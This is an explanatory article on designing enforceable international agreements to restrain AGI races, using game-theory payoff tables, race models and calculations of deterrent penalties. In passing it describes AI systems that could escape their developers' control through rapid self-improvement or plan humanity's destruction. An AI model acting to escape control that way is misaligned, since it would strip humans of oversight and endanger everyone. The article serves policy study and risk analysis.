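# Enforceable International Agreements on Safe AGI Development

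## What an enforceable agreement on AGI is

An enforceable international agreement on artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a binding agreement between states that limits how they and their companies develop AGI, or forbids them to build it, and that leaves violators worse off than if they had complied. It is meant to change developers' incentives. While the first to build AGI can expect a great advantage, a developer that stops to check whether its system is safe risks losing that advantage to one that does not.

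### AGI, racing and restraint

AGI is AI that matches humans across all cognitive domains, though definitions differ on how capable it must be. In *Against racing to AGI*, the philosophers Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) require systems to be at least as good as the most competent humans in every domain and able to pursue complex goals on their own over long periods. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) require only human-level ability in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a draft treaty with commentary from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American nonprofit. Superintelligence is AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks. In practice, an agreement against superintelligence has to cover AGI too. Scher and colleagues want to halt progress before anyone builds an AGI that could automate AI research,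 because such a system might set off capability gains that nobody could control.

These definitions are hard to use in a treaty. The draft by Scher and colleagues defines superintelligence as AI so far beyond human performance that it could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. Inspectors cannot safely test whether a system meets that definition. The draft therefore adds a presumption that any unauthorised development beyond the agreed limits is an attempt to build superintelligence.

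Since September 2026, "super intelligence" has also been used to mean AI in general. The White House said that month that the United States and China had agreed to use the term this way. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reported that it is President Trump's preferred name for the technology. The "Super Intelligence Dialogue" that the two governments announced at the same time is a forum on the risks and benefits of AI in general.

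Racing means developing AI as fast as possible to be first, and giving up some safety for speed. Under Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's definition, an actor races when it makes decisions about AI mainly to reach AGI before others. Such an actor avoids any rule that would slow it down and tries to slow its rivals. Restraint, the opposite policy, means slowing, limiting or stopping development when one could go faster.

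Much of the work on AI safety is of little use unless developers can hold back. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum explain why with a simple model from the philosopher Joe Carlsmith. Every developer has a capability frontier, the most capable system it has built or deployed, and a safety range, the highest level of capability it could handle safely. Safety research extends the range, while ordinary AI progress pushes the frontier outward. Tests for dangerous capabilities show how close the frontier is to the limit of the safety range. When the frontier is about to pass that limit, the developer has to hold back or build something unsafe. If it can't hold back, it has gained very little by running the tests.

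Competition puts a developer that holds back at a disadvantage. Suppose tests show two equally advanced developers that the next system would be unsafe. If one stops for a year to work on the problem and the other continues, then by the end of the year the less worried developer will have built the unsafe system anyway. Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025 that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. If the United States and China stopped together but nobody enforced the halt elsewhere, the next closest developer would probably catch up within a couple of years.

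Those figures are rough, and they can also be read more hopefully. A developer with a six-month lead can spend six months on safety if it is willing to give up its lead. Few developers have behaved as though they were willing. Elon Musk, whose company xAI builds frontier models (the most capable of their time), has indicated that he joined the race because he believed it would go ahead without him.

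### The central claim

In July 2025 Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argued that this incentive would reverse if violating an agreement brought "significant downsides exceeding the costs of satisfying the agreements", because safety-conscious actors would then have a competitive advantage instead of a disadvantage.

Suppose one company tests each AI system for months before release and its rival skips the tests. Without an agreement, testing puts the first company at a disadvantage because it delays release. If an agreement requires the tests and heavily penalizes companies that skip them, the first company takes on no new burden, while its rival must either start testing without having prepared for it or risk the penalty. Similarly, a government that already regulates its laboratories gives up less by signing than one that does not.

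How much the claim asks of a penalty depends on what goes into "costs". The compliance cost is everything a party gives up by keeping the agreement, including delay and forgone benefits, so it is far larger than the price of some tests. Many advocates of racing expect AGI to confer a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to let its holder dominate all rivals. If they are right, a state that holds back also gives up its chance at that lead, and a penalty of the size that regulators impose for skipped paperwork would not come near to balancing it. A government tempted to cheat will also discount the penalty by the chance that it gets away with the violation. Written out, the condition is:

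*probability that others catch and punish the violator × loss they then inflict > compliance cost*

The left-hand side is the expected penalty. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum do not spell out the probability, but they accept that enforcement would have to be very strong and might have to respond to rather small deviations. They found few concrete proposals for achieving this, and offer severe economic sanctions as a baseline. Their claim is best read as setting the standard that a design must meet, while leaving open whether any design can meet it.

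### Binding, verified, enforced and self-enforcing agreements

An agreement can be legally binding without being enforceable, though people often use "enforceable" to mean only "legally binding". A *binding* agreement creates an obligation under international law, and a state that breaks it acts unlawfully, but the breach need not have any further consequence. For example, the 1995 Protocol on Blinding Laser Weapons forbids its parties from using lasers designed to blind people permanently, or transferring them to anyone, yet it provides for no inspectors or penalties. It also does not prohibit testing such weapons, which is one reason Scher and colleagues, who cite it as a precedent, want stronger wording for AI.

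A *verified* agreement lets the parties check whether each of them is complying. For example, under the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons, in force since 1970, each member without nuclear weapons agrees with the International Atomic Energy Agency on the details of inspections. Inspectors can report a hidden facility, but they cannot remove a state's incentive to hide it. For AI, *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)* (Martin and Kelly, 2026) argues that states can constrain frontier development in ways that outsiders can verify and independently audit. Even if that is right, someone still has to decide what happens to a state that fails the audit.

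An *enforced* agreement changes the payoff of violating it. For example, when a government loses a World Trade Organization dispute and ignores the ruling, the winner can get permission to raise tariffs on the loser's exports, so violating the rules costs the loser money. This arrangement proved fragile when the United States blocked new appointments to the appeals body until, in 2019, it had too few judges to hear appeals. After that, a losing government could stall the penalty by filing an appeal.

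A *self-enforcing* agreement is one that the parties keep because doing so is in their interest. In 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to set up a direct communications line between their governments. Either could have cut the line at any time, but each wanted to be able to reach the other in an emergency, so the agreement needed no inspectors or penalties.

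Reciprocity can make other agreements self-enforcing. A state may keep a tariff agreement it would like to break because breaking it would end the other side's cooperation for years. This works only if the state still needs that cooperation in the future. An AGI agreement has to deal with breakout, in which a party secretly or openly violates the agreement by advancing its AI to try to gain a lead before others can respond. Scher and colleagues hold that a breakout to superintelligence must not happen even once. If a single successful breakout would settle the contest, the threat to stop cooperating afterwards would not deter anyone, and the parties would need penalties that take effect before a breakout succeeds.

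### States and their companies

Treaties bind states, but companies build most frontier AI. Older arms control seldom had this difficulty. The 1991 START treaty, for example, limited missiles and bombers that belonged to the two governments that signed it. The first article of the draft by Scher and colleagues therefore contains two promises. Each party undertakes not to develop superintelligence itself and "prohibits and prevents all such development" within its borders and jurisdiction. To keep the second promise, a government needs domestic law, officials with access to private data centres, and the will to punish some of its most valuable companies.

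A violation can therefore start with either a company or its government. A company may deceive a government that intends to comply, or a government may knowingly let a company do what the treaty forbids. The two cases can look similar from abroad, but they call for different responses.

A state can fine a laboratory, seize its chips or prosecute its managers, so it can end a race among its own companies by ordinary regulation. Nobody has comparable powers over governments. Competition with other countries often stops a state from regulating its companies this way. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum note that OpenAI has argued against particular rules, such as those on the use of copyrighted material, because they would hurt the United States in its contest with China. An international agreement would make domestic limits easier to defend, since the rival state would have accepted the same ones,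 but it would have no effect until each state passed those limits itself.

Company pledges do not fill this gap. In the autumn of 2026, the White House and some leading AI companies released a "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities", which *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* (Londono, 2026) describes as a voluntary document that points toward self-regulation. A voluntary pledge binds only the companies that want to keep it, and the industry is split. Executives linked to Anthropic, OpenAI and SpaceX have urged a slowdown, while the heads of Nvidia and Meta want to continue at full speed (*UN chief calls for independent oversight of AI risks*, The Brussels Times, 2026). UN Secretary-General António Guterres told the Security Council in November that the companies building these systems must also be accountable. He drew a comparison with aviation, medicine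 and nuclear energy, where the public came to trust the technology because governments held its makers to account (*UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI*, Xinhua, 2026).

As of December 2026, no binding agreement limits AGI development, though some have been proposed. UN Secretary-General Guterres has asked for a global framework within a year (Euronews, 2026, *UN chief urges nations to establish AI safety safeguards within a year*). In September, Singapore proposed a UN convention on AI safety. Its foreign minister thinks it is too late to ask for a pause (Garekar, 2026, *Singapore proposes a UN framework convention on AI safety*).

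### The prisoner's dilemma and the stag hunt

An agreement may need penalties, or only a way for the parties to reassure one another, depending on how each party ranks the possible outcomes. Game theory, which studies choices whose results depend on what others choose, has two standard models for this.

Picture two countries that share a fishery and have agreed to limit their catch. Each can cooperate by keeping to the limit or defect by exceeding it. In the prisoner's dilemma they rank the four outcomes like this:

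| Prisoner's dilemma | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| **A cooperates** | A: second. B: second | A: worst. B: best |
| **A defects** | A: best. B: worst | A: third. B: third |

If B cooperates, A gets its best outcome by defecting and its second-best by cooperating. If B defects, A gets its third-best outcome by defecting and its worst by cooperating. Defecting is therefore better for A in both columns of the table, and the same reasoning holds for B. So both defect and get their third-best outcome, although they could have had their second-best if both had cooperated.

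The stag hunt takes its name from a story by Rousseau. Two hunters can catch a stag only if they work together, but either can catch a hare alone.

| Stag hunt | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| **A cooperates** | A: best. B: best | A: worst. B: second |
| **A defects** | A: second. B: worst | A: third. B: third |

Now A's best reply is to match B's choice. Mutual cooperation is stable once both sides expect it, and so is mutual defection. Each side may want the stag but still go after the hare because it doubts that the other will stay at its post.

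Verification may be enough in a stag hunt, where each party prefers to keep the agreement if the other does and lacks only the assurance that the other will. Wagman (2026) describes this situation in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, arguing that it makes sense for either power to hold back only when it can be confident that limits bind its rival too. Verification would achieve much less in a prisoner's dilemma, because a party does better by cheating even when it is certain that its rival is complying.

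Enforcement can turn the prisoner's dilemma into the stag hunt, shown in the second table. If the penalty for cheating on a partner who complies is large enough, that outcome drops from best to second best, and mutual cooperation becomes the best. With only two parties, a penalty may achieve no more than that, because if both break the agreement, nobody is left to punish them. Even a well-enforced agreement between two rivals therefore needs verification, so that neither defects out of fear that the other is about to. People dispute which of the two tables fits the AI race, and advocates of racing mostly reason as if it were the prisoner's dilemma.

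### The order of the decisions

Designing or judging such an agreement means answering questions in order, because each answer depends on the one before. The first is how much a government expects to gain by racing, which determines how tempted it will be to cheat. Here the designer also has to answer those who think racing is the better policy. The stronger the temptation, the larger the expected penalty must be. Past treaties give some idea of which penalties governments have been willing to carry out.

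With that settled, the designer can draft the obligation, which sets out what is prohibited and until when. The obligation determines what inspectors look for, and they must find it within the response window, the time others have to answer a breakout before it succeeds. The designer then chooses penalties, which range from trade measures to sabotage and military force. Some strategists would rely on the threat of sabotage with no treaty at all. The agreement also needs inducements for states that would prefer to stay outside as free riders, benefiting from others' restraint without limiting themselves. The United States and China must both be willing to sign, since most frontier development takes place there.

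## What governments gain by racing and by holding back

Advocates of racing and many of their critics agree that AGI would give great power to whoever controlled it, but they disagree about whether a government serves its own interest by trying to build it first.

### The case for racing

The best-known version of the argument comes from *Situational Awareness*, a forecast published in June 2024 by Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher. He expected superintelligence to give a military advantage comparable perhaps only to that of nuclear weapons. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024), a critique of racing, quotes his prediction that "those who have it will wield complete dominance over those who don't".

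AGI could perform most kinds of work, including scientific research, so a state running many copies of it could speed up both its economy and its weapons programmes. AI can also contribute to AI research, and if each generation of systems helps to build the next one sooner, a lead of a few months could grow until nobody could close it. A government that waited to see whether this would happen might find out too late to respond.

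A government that held back alone would not remove the danger, because rivals could carry on. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, published a call to prohibit superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it is safe. The American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, replied that an American moratorium would "hand an enormous advantage to China", as *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) reports. It pointed to Alibaba, whose chief executive had announced a roadmap to superintelligence with more than $53 billion of investment. The US government's AI Action Plan of July 2025 called it "imperative that the United States and its allies win this race". *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) lists people who have argued that a rival will press ahead if one side slows down, including the economist Tyler Cowen in September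 2026.

Many advocates of racing accept that AGI could be dangerous but think safety research depends on frontier models. Researchers cannot be sure that methods tested on weak systems will work on stronger ones, and stronger systems can do some of the research themselves. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum note that OpenAI once planned to build an automated researcher of roughly human ability to work on alignment, the problem of making AI act as its developers or users intend. If a pause slows safety research as much as it slows the rest of AI development, it adds little safety. A pause also delays whatever cures and economic growth AGI would bring.

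This case for racing is strong, partly because a government could accept it even if it regarded AGI as a grave risk and preferred that nobody built it. Such a government could also support a slowdown that its rivals joined, since the argument is mainly against slowing down alone. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, wrote in 2024 that democracies should use AI to achieve "robust military superiority". By September 2026, as Fudenberg and Koh record, he was calling for frontier AI development to slow so that safety research and institutions could catch up.

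### Four payoff tables

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum present the case for racing as a prisoner's dilemma, then change its payoffs one at a time until it becomes a stag hunt. Because the two states in their example are alike, their four tables can be combined into one. Each row shows a state's payoff in each situation, on an arbitrary scale, with the new number in bold.

| Argument | Both hold back | Race alone | Hold back alone | Both race |
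|---|---|---|---|---|
| The case for racing | 3 | 4 | 0 | 2 |
| A race is more dangerous than its advocates think | 3 | 4 | 0 | **1** |
| Winning is worth less than they think | 3 | **3** | 0 | 1 |
| Cooperation has benefits of its own | **5** | 3 | 0 | 1 |

In the top row, racing pays 4 instead of 3 if the rival holds back, and 2 instead of 0 if it races.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum lower the value of a mutual race from 2 to 1 because several dangers would remain even if alignment research succeeded. A small group might use obedient AGI to seize power. A state that expected to lose might start a preventive war. Rapid disruptions might accumulate until institutions broke down, or competition might push people to hand more and more decisions to machines. Laws and treaties that could reduce these dangers take time to make, and better models will not speed up that process much. A race also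 leaves less time for alignment research. If development runs twice as fast, researchers have half as long to study each generation of systems.

These are good reasons to dread a race, but they only lower what both states get if they race. Racing is still each state's better reply to either choice by the other. If the payoff when both race fell below 0, a state would rather lose the race than join it. The game would then be chicken, in which each side wants to race only if the other holds back. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum mention that human extinction may be much worse than domination by a rival, but they leave this possibility out of the tables.

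They then lower the value of racing alone from 4 to 3, because AGI may not confer a decisive strategic advantage. A system at capability level 30 might overpower a rival at level 15 but not one at level 29. Large leads are also hard to keep. In 2025 AI companies could not reliably stop a capable state from stealing a model's weights, the numbers produced by training that are needed to run a copy. A rival that saw itself falling behind might resort to sabotage. And if AI systems improved themselves very quickly, the leading state might lose control of them and so have no advantage.

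According to Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, racing is then no longer the dominant strategy. This is true only of strict dominance, because racing now does as well as restraint against a rival that holds back, and better against a rival that races. A state with any doubt that its rival will hold back would still race.

The payoffs form a stag hunt only in the bottom row, where the value of mutual restraint rises from 3 to 5. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that cooperation, perhaps combined with deterrence, would reduce the risks of AI and might make war less likely. Most of the argument depends on this increase, which is also the hardest step to defend because the cheat's payoff stays at 3. Some benefits of cooperation, such as shared safety research and calmer relations, would also reach a state that signed the agreement and raced in secret, at least until others caught it. If these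 benefits raised the cheat's payoff by 2 as well, cheating would again be worth as much as complying. The value of 5 is also justified only if the agreement works, which is what a designer is trying to establish.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum say that readers should attach little weight to the numbers beyond their order. The order is enough to tell which game the states are playing. But a government in a stag hunt also needs to know how sure it must be of its rival, and that depends on the distances between the numbers. Let *q* be the probability that the rival holds back. With the numbers in the bottom row, holding back is at least as good as racing when

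*5q ≥ 3q + 1 × (1 − q)*

which means that *q* must be at least one third. If mutual restraint were worth 3.1 instead of 5, the order would be the same, but the government would have to be about 91 percent sure. A penalty for cheating lowers the 3 and so reduces the confidence that each side needs.

### Whether racing defeats itself

Katzke and Futerman argue against racing from the same premises used to argue for it. They assume that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage, and that states understand this and care most about their own survival.

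On these assumptions, a superintelligence project could provoke a war before it was finished. If the system would let its owner disarm a nuclear power, that power has a reason to attack first, perhaps with cyberattacks or conventional weapons in the hope of keeping the war limited. The premises include that the rival understands what is at stake. The racing state could try to keep the project secret, but data centres of the size required would be hard to hide. The rival might hold off if it still expected to win, but the race would then be so close that the leader had no time to spare for safety. Espionage would let the rival keep up, and preventing it would give the rival more reason to attack.

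Winning the race would bring further dangers. A system able to defeat the great powers' armed forces would also threaten the state that built it, if that state lost control. To outrun every rival, the system would probably have to improve extremely fast, leaving little time to develop ways of controlling it. Even if it stayed under control, the company, project leader or security agency in charge of it would have the same overwhelming advantage over its own country that the country had over others. The United States could then lose the liberal democracy that some Americans want to race to protect.

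This argument is most effective against people who hold the premises in their strongest form. Someone who expects AGI to bring a large but not decisive advantage can also expect rivals to complain rather than attack. That makes racing easier to defend, although the smaller advantage is also a weaker reason to race.

Katzke and Futerman themselves describe a case in which a state would still race. Suppose American leaders believe they have a 10 percent chance of losing control of superintelligence if they race, and that China has a 20 percent chance of building it if they hold back, which they consider just as bad. Leaders concerned only with national survival would take the 10 percent risk. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) similarly warns that officials might tolerate a double-digit risk of losing control if lagging behind a rival seemed unacceptable.

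An agreement would change these leaders' choice if it reduced the chance of a Chinese superintelligence to below 10 percent. If they put their own risk of losing control at only 2 percent, the agreement would have to reduce the chance of a Chinese superintelligence to below 2 percent. A government that has more trust in its own engineers therefore needs a more reliable agreement.

Katzke and Futerman are more optimistic. They regard the situation as a stag hunt in which mutual restraint is far better than any other outcome. Payoffs that fit their description are 10 for mutual restraint, 2 for racing alone, 1 for a mutual race and 0 for holding back alone. With these numbers, a state does better by holding back if it sees more than about an 11 percent chance that its rival will do the same, so imperfect verification would be enough. They add that the prospect of war might make formal enforcement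 unnecessary. But the prospect of war is itself a penalty, even if no treaty provides for it, and it deters a violator only if others notice the violation in time and are willing to fight over it.

Dasdan (2026), in *The Tragedy of Productivity*, argues instead that AI development is a prisoner's dilemma, provided that racing is the better choice whatever others do and that everyone would still prefer joint restraint to a race. Whether these conditions hold depends on what governments believe about the gains from winning and the danger of racing, as do Katzke and Futerman's numbers.

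### What rivals know about one another

A payoff table gives each state only two choices, but a real developer can give up a little safety for a little speed. How much safety it gives up depends partly on how close it thinks its rivals are. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models this trade-off.

Each team in the model has some capability, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum *μ*, and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety, and the team with the highest score builds the first powerful AI. The winner's safety level is its probability of avoiding disaster, so a winner with *s* = 0.7 has a 30 percent chance of causing one. A successful AI is worth 1 to the team that builds it, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. If one team succeeds, each of the others receives 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for enmity. At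 *e* = 1, a team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose that nobody knows any team's capability, including its own. A team that trims its safety slightly gains a slightly better chance of winning, but it runs more risk if it would have won anyway. With *n* teams, these two effects balance at

*s = μ / (e × n)*

or at full safety if that number is above 1. Less enmity and fewer teams make the race safer. So does a larger *μ*, which means that skill matters more than risk-taking.

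Armstrong and colleagues also solve the model for teams that know their own capability and for teams that know everyone's. With two teams and *μ* = 1.5, their formulas give these probabilities of disaster:

| Enmity | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Every team knows both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25% | 50% | 52% |
| 0.5 | 0% | 33% | 30% |

In both rows, the risk is lowest when teams have no information about capabilities. A team that learns it is weak has a reason to take more risk, and two teams that learn they are nearly equal both have a reason to cut corners on safety. When capabilities are public, how safely the leader acts depends entirely on the size of its lead. With maximum enmity and no information, going from two teams to five raises the probability of disaster from 25 to 70 percent.

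This complicates the design of an agreement, because inspectors who report each side's progress might make the race worse. But Armstrong and colleagues assume that the team with the highest score always wins. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, allow for luck. They call a race highly decisive when a small lead nearly guarantees victory, and less decisive when a state that is slightly behind still has a good chance of winning.

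They find that more decisive races are usually more dangerous, because giving up the same amount of safety raises a state's chance of winning by more. States that learn about each other's capabilities compete less if they discover they are far apart, but cut back sharply on safety if they discover they are close. Public information about capabilities is riskier than private information only when decisiveness is high. At lower levels, the reduced competition between states that are far apart outweighs the safety cuts by states that are close.

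Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate this with cases from the Cold War. In 1957 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted that his factories were producing missiles like sausages. The United States could not check the claim, believed it was far behind, and built missiles rapidly. By 1961 it had 40 intercontinental missiles and had learned that the Soviet Union had only 4. Sputnik, launched the same year as the boast, showed publicly that the Soviet Union was slightly ahead in space, and the United States gave new priority to a satellite programme it had neglected. South Africa built nuclear weapons in secret without starting a race. Argentina and Brazil, which know how far they are behind the nuclear powers, have not tried to catch up. Emery-Xu and colleagues chose these cases to explain their model, so the cases do not test it, and each has other plausible explanations.

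The history of the atomic bomb suggests that beliefs about how decisive a technology will be can change during a single race. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium needed for a bomb ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and American, German and Soviet scientists were still publishing important results on fission. By 1942 the estimates had narrowed enough for American officials to forecast when they would have a bomb. They spent heavily on the project and went ahead with the first test, although the physicist Edward Teller had worried that a nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere. If AGI follows this pattern, governments will become less willing to hold back as they become surer of how to build it.

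Whether a government races also depends on how hostile the rivals are. Stafford, Trager and Dafoe find in *Safety Not Guaranteed* that when rivals are only moderately hostile, the one behind does not use a risky technology unless it catches up with the leader. If bitter rivals believe that a small lead would be decisive, inspections under an agreement between them should ideally show whether each side is within the limits while revealing as little as possible about how close it is to AGI.

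### Pacing the frontier

In the models above, each side decides only once. In practice, a slowdown would be a long series of decisions, in which each side watches the other and can speed up again. The economists Fudenberg and Koh published a model of this in September 2026. In it, two AI firms can each choose at every moment to develop at any speed from 0, a complete pause, to 1, a race.

The *capability frontier* in the model is the capability of whichever firm is ahead. The *safety threshold* is the highest AI capability that the world can handle, and it rises at a constant speed *g*, between 0 and 1, as safety research and institutions improve. A disaster can happen at any moment while the frontier is above the threshold, but not otherwise. Its probability per unit of time, called the hazard, can increase as the frontier moves further above the threshold. A disaster permanently ends both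 firms' profits, whichever firm caused it.

Until then, a firm's own capability raises its profits at a rate *α*, and its rival's capability lowers them at a smaller rate *β*. Fudenberg and Koh compare both firms racing forever with a pattern they call pacing. Under pacing, firms that are level at the threshold advance together at speed *g*, so the frontier never gets ahead of safety. If one firm is behind, it races to catch up, and the leader chooses when to wait for it.

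A firm that races instead of pacing gains an extra 1 − *g* of capability per unit of time. If both race, their profits grow faster by (1 − *g*)(*α* − *β*), because each also suffers from the other's progress. A firm that slows down while its rival keeps racing gives up the full (1 − *g*)*α*. Comparing these amounts with the hazard, averaged in a suitable way over the course of a race, gives three regions:

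| Hazard | Which pattern is an equilibrium |
|---|---|
| Below (1 − *g*)(*α* − *β*) | Only racing |
| Between the two cutoffs | Both racing and pacing |
| Above (1 − *g*)*α* | Only pacing |

In an equilibrium, neither firm can gain by changing its behaviour alone. With *α* = 2, *β* = 1 and *g* = 0.5, the hazard cutoffs are 0.5 and 1. Between the cutoffs, the situation resembles the stag hunt. At a hazard of 0.9, for example, both firms would earn more if both paced, but a firm whose rival will race regardless does better to race too. Above 1, a firm gains by slowing down for a while even if its rival races.

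When the hazard is below 0.5, both firms earn more by racing together than by pacing together, so they are not in a prisoner's dilemma and have no common interest in an agreement. Other people might still want one, because the firms consider only their own lost profits from a disaster.

Faster safety research makes pacing easier to sustain. If *g* rises from 0.5 to 0.75 in this example, the cutoffs fall to 0.25 and 0.5, and pacing is then the only remaining outcome at a constant hazard of 0.9. But Fudenberg and Koh assume that the threshold rises at the same speed whatever the firms do. Advocates of racing would object that safety research slows down when frontier development does. If they are right, pacing is worth less than the model implies.

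The model so far assumes that each firm sees at once when the other speeds up and can respond by racing. But companies develop models internally before releasing them, so Fudenberg and Koh add a lag *L* between building a model and deploying it, during which the rival cannot see it. A firm that starts racing in secret builds a lead of *L*(1 − *g*) before its rival can react, and it can keep that lead afterwards. In the intermediate region, as long as the hazard stays below the upper cutoff, pacing lasts only if the lag is short enough.

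The tolerable lag in detecting cheating shrinks quickly as the danger falls. With the values above, a discount rate of 3 and a constant hazard of 0.9, their formula gives a maximum lag of about 0.61 units of time. At a hazard of 0.6, the maximum is about 0.09, so two firms that think the danger is a third lower would have to detect cheating about seven times as fast. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that outside evaluators working inside the companies could reduce the lag by reporting on models before release.

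The paper says only that its results "might also apply" to competition between the United States and China. A government that cared about its citizens' lives as well as its revenue would lose more in a disaster, which favours pacing. On the other hand, a leader in the model earns more but never wins outright. Its rival can always respond, and the prospect of that response makes pacing possible in the intermediate region. A decisive strategic advantage would remove that prospect.

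### What decides how much enforcement is needed

These models disagree less than they appear to. The need for enforcement depends mainly on how much danger a government sees, how much it expects to gain by winning, and whether it believes a small lead would decide the race. Roussel, Dung and colleagues combine these factors in a model of two states choosing whether to race to superintelligence or pause. They assume racing carries a 15 percent risk of catastrophe and allow the catastrophe to be worse than losing to a rival.

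Both states pause if they fear catastrophe enough, and both race if their fear is weak. In between, they may not trust each other, or they may want different things. A leader that expects to win anyway can accept a pause, while the state behind it sees a chance to overtake. In that case, an agreement mainly has to restrain the state that is behind. Roussel and colleagues also find that moderate uncertainty about whether superintelligence is possible makes pausing more attractive, because neither state can count on winning.

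*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) reaches a much bleaker result, in which players race "regardless of how large the catastrophe is". A catastrophe would hurt winner and loser alike, so its harm cancels out when each player compares racing with holding back. This reasoning makes sense for a government that expects its rival to build an equally dangerous system anyway, but it fails if, as Roussel and colleagues assume, a pause makes catastrophe less likely. Fear of AGI therefore leads a government to hold back only if the government thinks that doing so will reduce the danger.

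A simplified calculation using Roussel and colleagues' variables assumes two equal states. If both hold back, each has an even chance of eventually building superintelligence safely. If one cheats, it improves its chance of winning but risks a catastrophe. The table shows how bad a catastrophe must be, as a multiple of the value of a safe win, for a self-interested state to comply even with no penalty for cheating.

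| What the state believes | How bad a catastrophe must be |
|---|---|
| 15% risk, the loser gets nothing, and cheating guarantees victory | 2.3 |
| As in the top row, but the risk is 5% | 9 |
| As in the top row, but the loser still gets 30% of the value of winning | 1.3 |
| As in the top row, but a cheat wins only three times in four | 1.2 |

Roussel and colleagues based their 15 percent figure on expert surveys, but the median forecast of human extinction in these surveys is often nearer 5 percent. Leaders who believed the lower number would comply voluntarily only if they thought a catastrophe would be at least nine times as bad as victory would be good.

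If a state's fear of catastrophe is below the number in its row, the expected penalty for cheating has to make up the difference. For example, suppose a state with the beliefs in the top row considers a catastrophe exactly as bad as a safe win is good. Cheating is then worth 0.70 to it and mutual restraint 0.50, so the expected penalty must exceed a fifth of the value of winning the race.

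## How large the penalty for cheating must be

A penalty deters a government from cheating if the government expects to lose at least as much by cheating as it would gain. The calculations below start from the payoffs that Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reach after accounting for the dangers of a race: 4 for racing alone, 3 for mutual restraint, 1 for mutual racing and 0 for holding back while the rival races. The calculations therefore give the size of the penalty relative to these payoffs, not in money.

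### The deterrence condition

Let *q* now stand for the probability that others catch a cheater and punish it, and *L* for the loss they inflict. A state that complies alongside a complying rival gets 3. If it cheats and keeps its lead even when caught, it gets 4 minus an average penalty of *qL*. Complying is at least as good when

*4 − qL ≤ 3*, or *qL ≥ 1*

The 1 on the right is what the state gives up by not racing alone. If inspectors catch one cheater in four, *L* must be at least 4, or four times the gain from cheating, because three cheaters in four escape the penalty. A penalty of 4 would leave a caught cheater with nothing, like a state that had held back while its rival raced.

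Much less is necessary if detection also undoes the lead. Suppose the rival finds out early enough to resume racing and draw level. The caught cheater then gets 1, the payoff of a mutual race, minus any added penalty. The condition becomes

*4(1 − q) + q(1 − L) ≤ 3*, or *q(3 + L) ≥ 1*

A cheater who is caught already loses 3 by losing the lead, so catching one cheater in three is enough to deter cheating with no added penalty. If inspectors catch only one in four, an added penalty of 1 is enough. It would have to be 4 if cheaters who were caught kept their lead.

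In practice, detection would probably undo only part of a lead. Inspectors can insist that a state delete a model, but the state's researchers will remember which methods worked. If detection removes half the lead, a caught cheater loses 1.5 instead of 3, and inspectors have to catch two cheaters in three.

A designer can therefore reduce the gain from cheating as well as raise the penalty. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) compares agreements to find which would least increase the first defecting state's chance of winning.

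### A larger prize

With a payoff of 4 for racing alone, winning is worth only a little more than mutual restraint. People who expect AGI to bring a decisive strategic advantage would value winning far more. If racing alone is worth 20 and the other payoffs stay the same, a state gains 17 by cheating. The two conditions become *qL ≥ 17* and *q(19 + L) ≥ 17*. The table gives the smallest penalty that deters cheating in each case.

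| Chance of catching a cheater | Prize of 4, cheater keeps its lead | Prize of 4, cheater loses its lead | Prize of 20, cheater keeps its lead | Prize of 20, cheater loses its lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 4 | 1 | 68 | 49 |
| 50% | 2 | 0 | 34 | 15 |
| 90% | 1.1 | 0 | 18.9 | 0 |

With the larger prize, inspectors have to catch about 89 percent of cheaters if the only consequence is losing the lead. If they catch a quarter and the cheaters keep their leads, the penalty has to be 68, more than three times the value of winning. It is hard to think of a sanction that would outweigh world domination by that much. When the prize is very large, better detection and a quick response are more realistic aims than a harsher penalty. The response also has to be thorough, because if it undoes only half of the advantage, deterrence requires an added penalty of 7.5 even when inspectors catch every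 cheater.

Very large penalties also make an agreement dangerous for honest states, because inspectors make mistakes. If they wrongly accuse a complying state with probability *f*, complying is worth *3 − fL*, and the condition for a cheater that keeps its lead changes from *qL ≥ 17* to *(q − f)L ≥ 17*. With a 25 percent chance of catching a cheater and a 5 percent chance of a false accusation, the penalty must be at least 85. At that penalty, an honest state would expect to lose 4.25 to false accusations, which is more than the 3 it gains from mutual restraint, so it would do better in an open race than by signing. With a prize of 4, the same error rate raises the minimum penalty only from 4 to 5, and an honest state would expect to lose 0.25.

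### Penalties that come too late

Sanctions hurt a state that still needs other countries' goods, money or goodwill, but a state with a decisive strategic advantage could ignore them or force the others to lift them. *L* is then zero, whatever penalty the treaty prescribes. A government planning a breakout knows this before it starts, so a penalty that would arrive only after a decisive win does not deter it.

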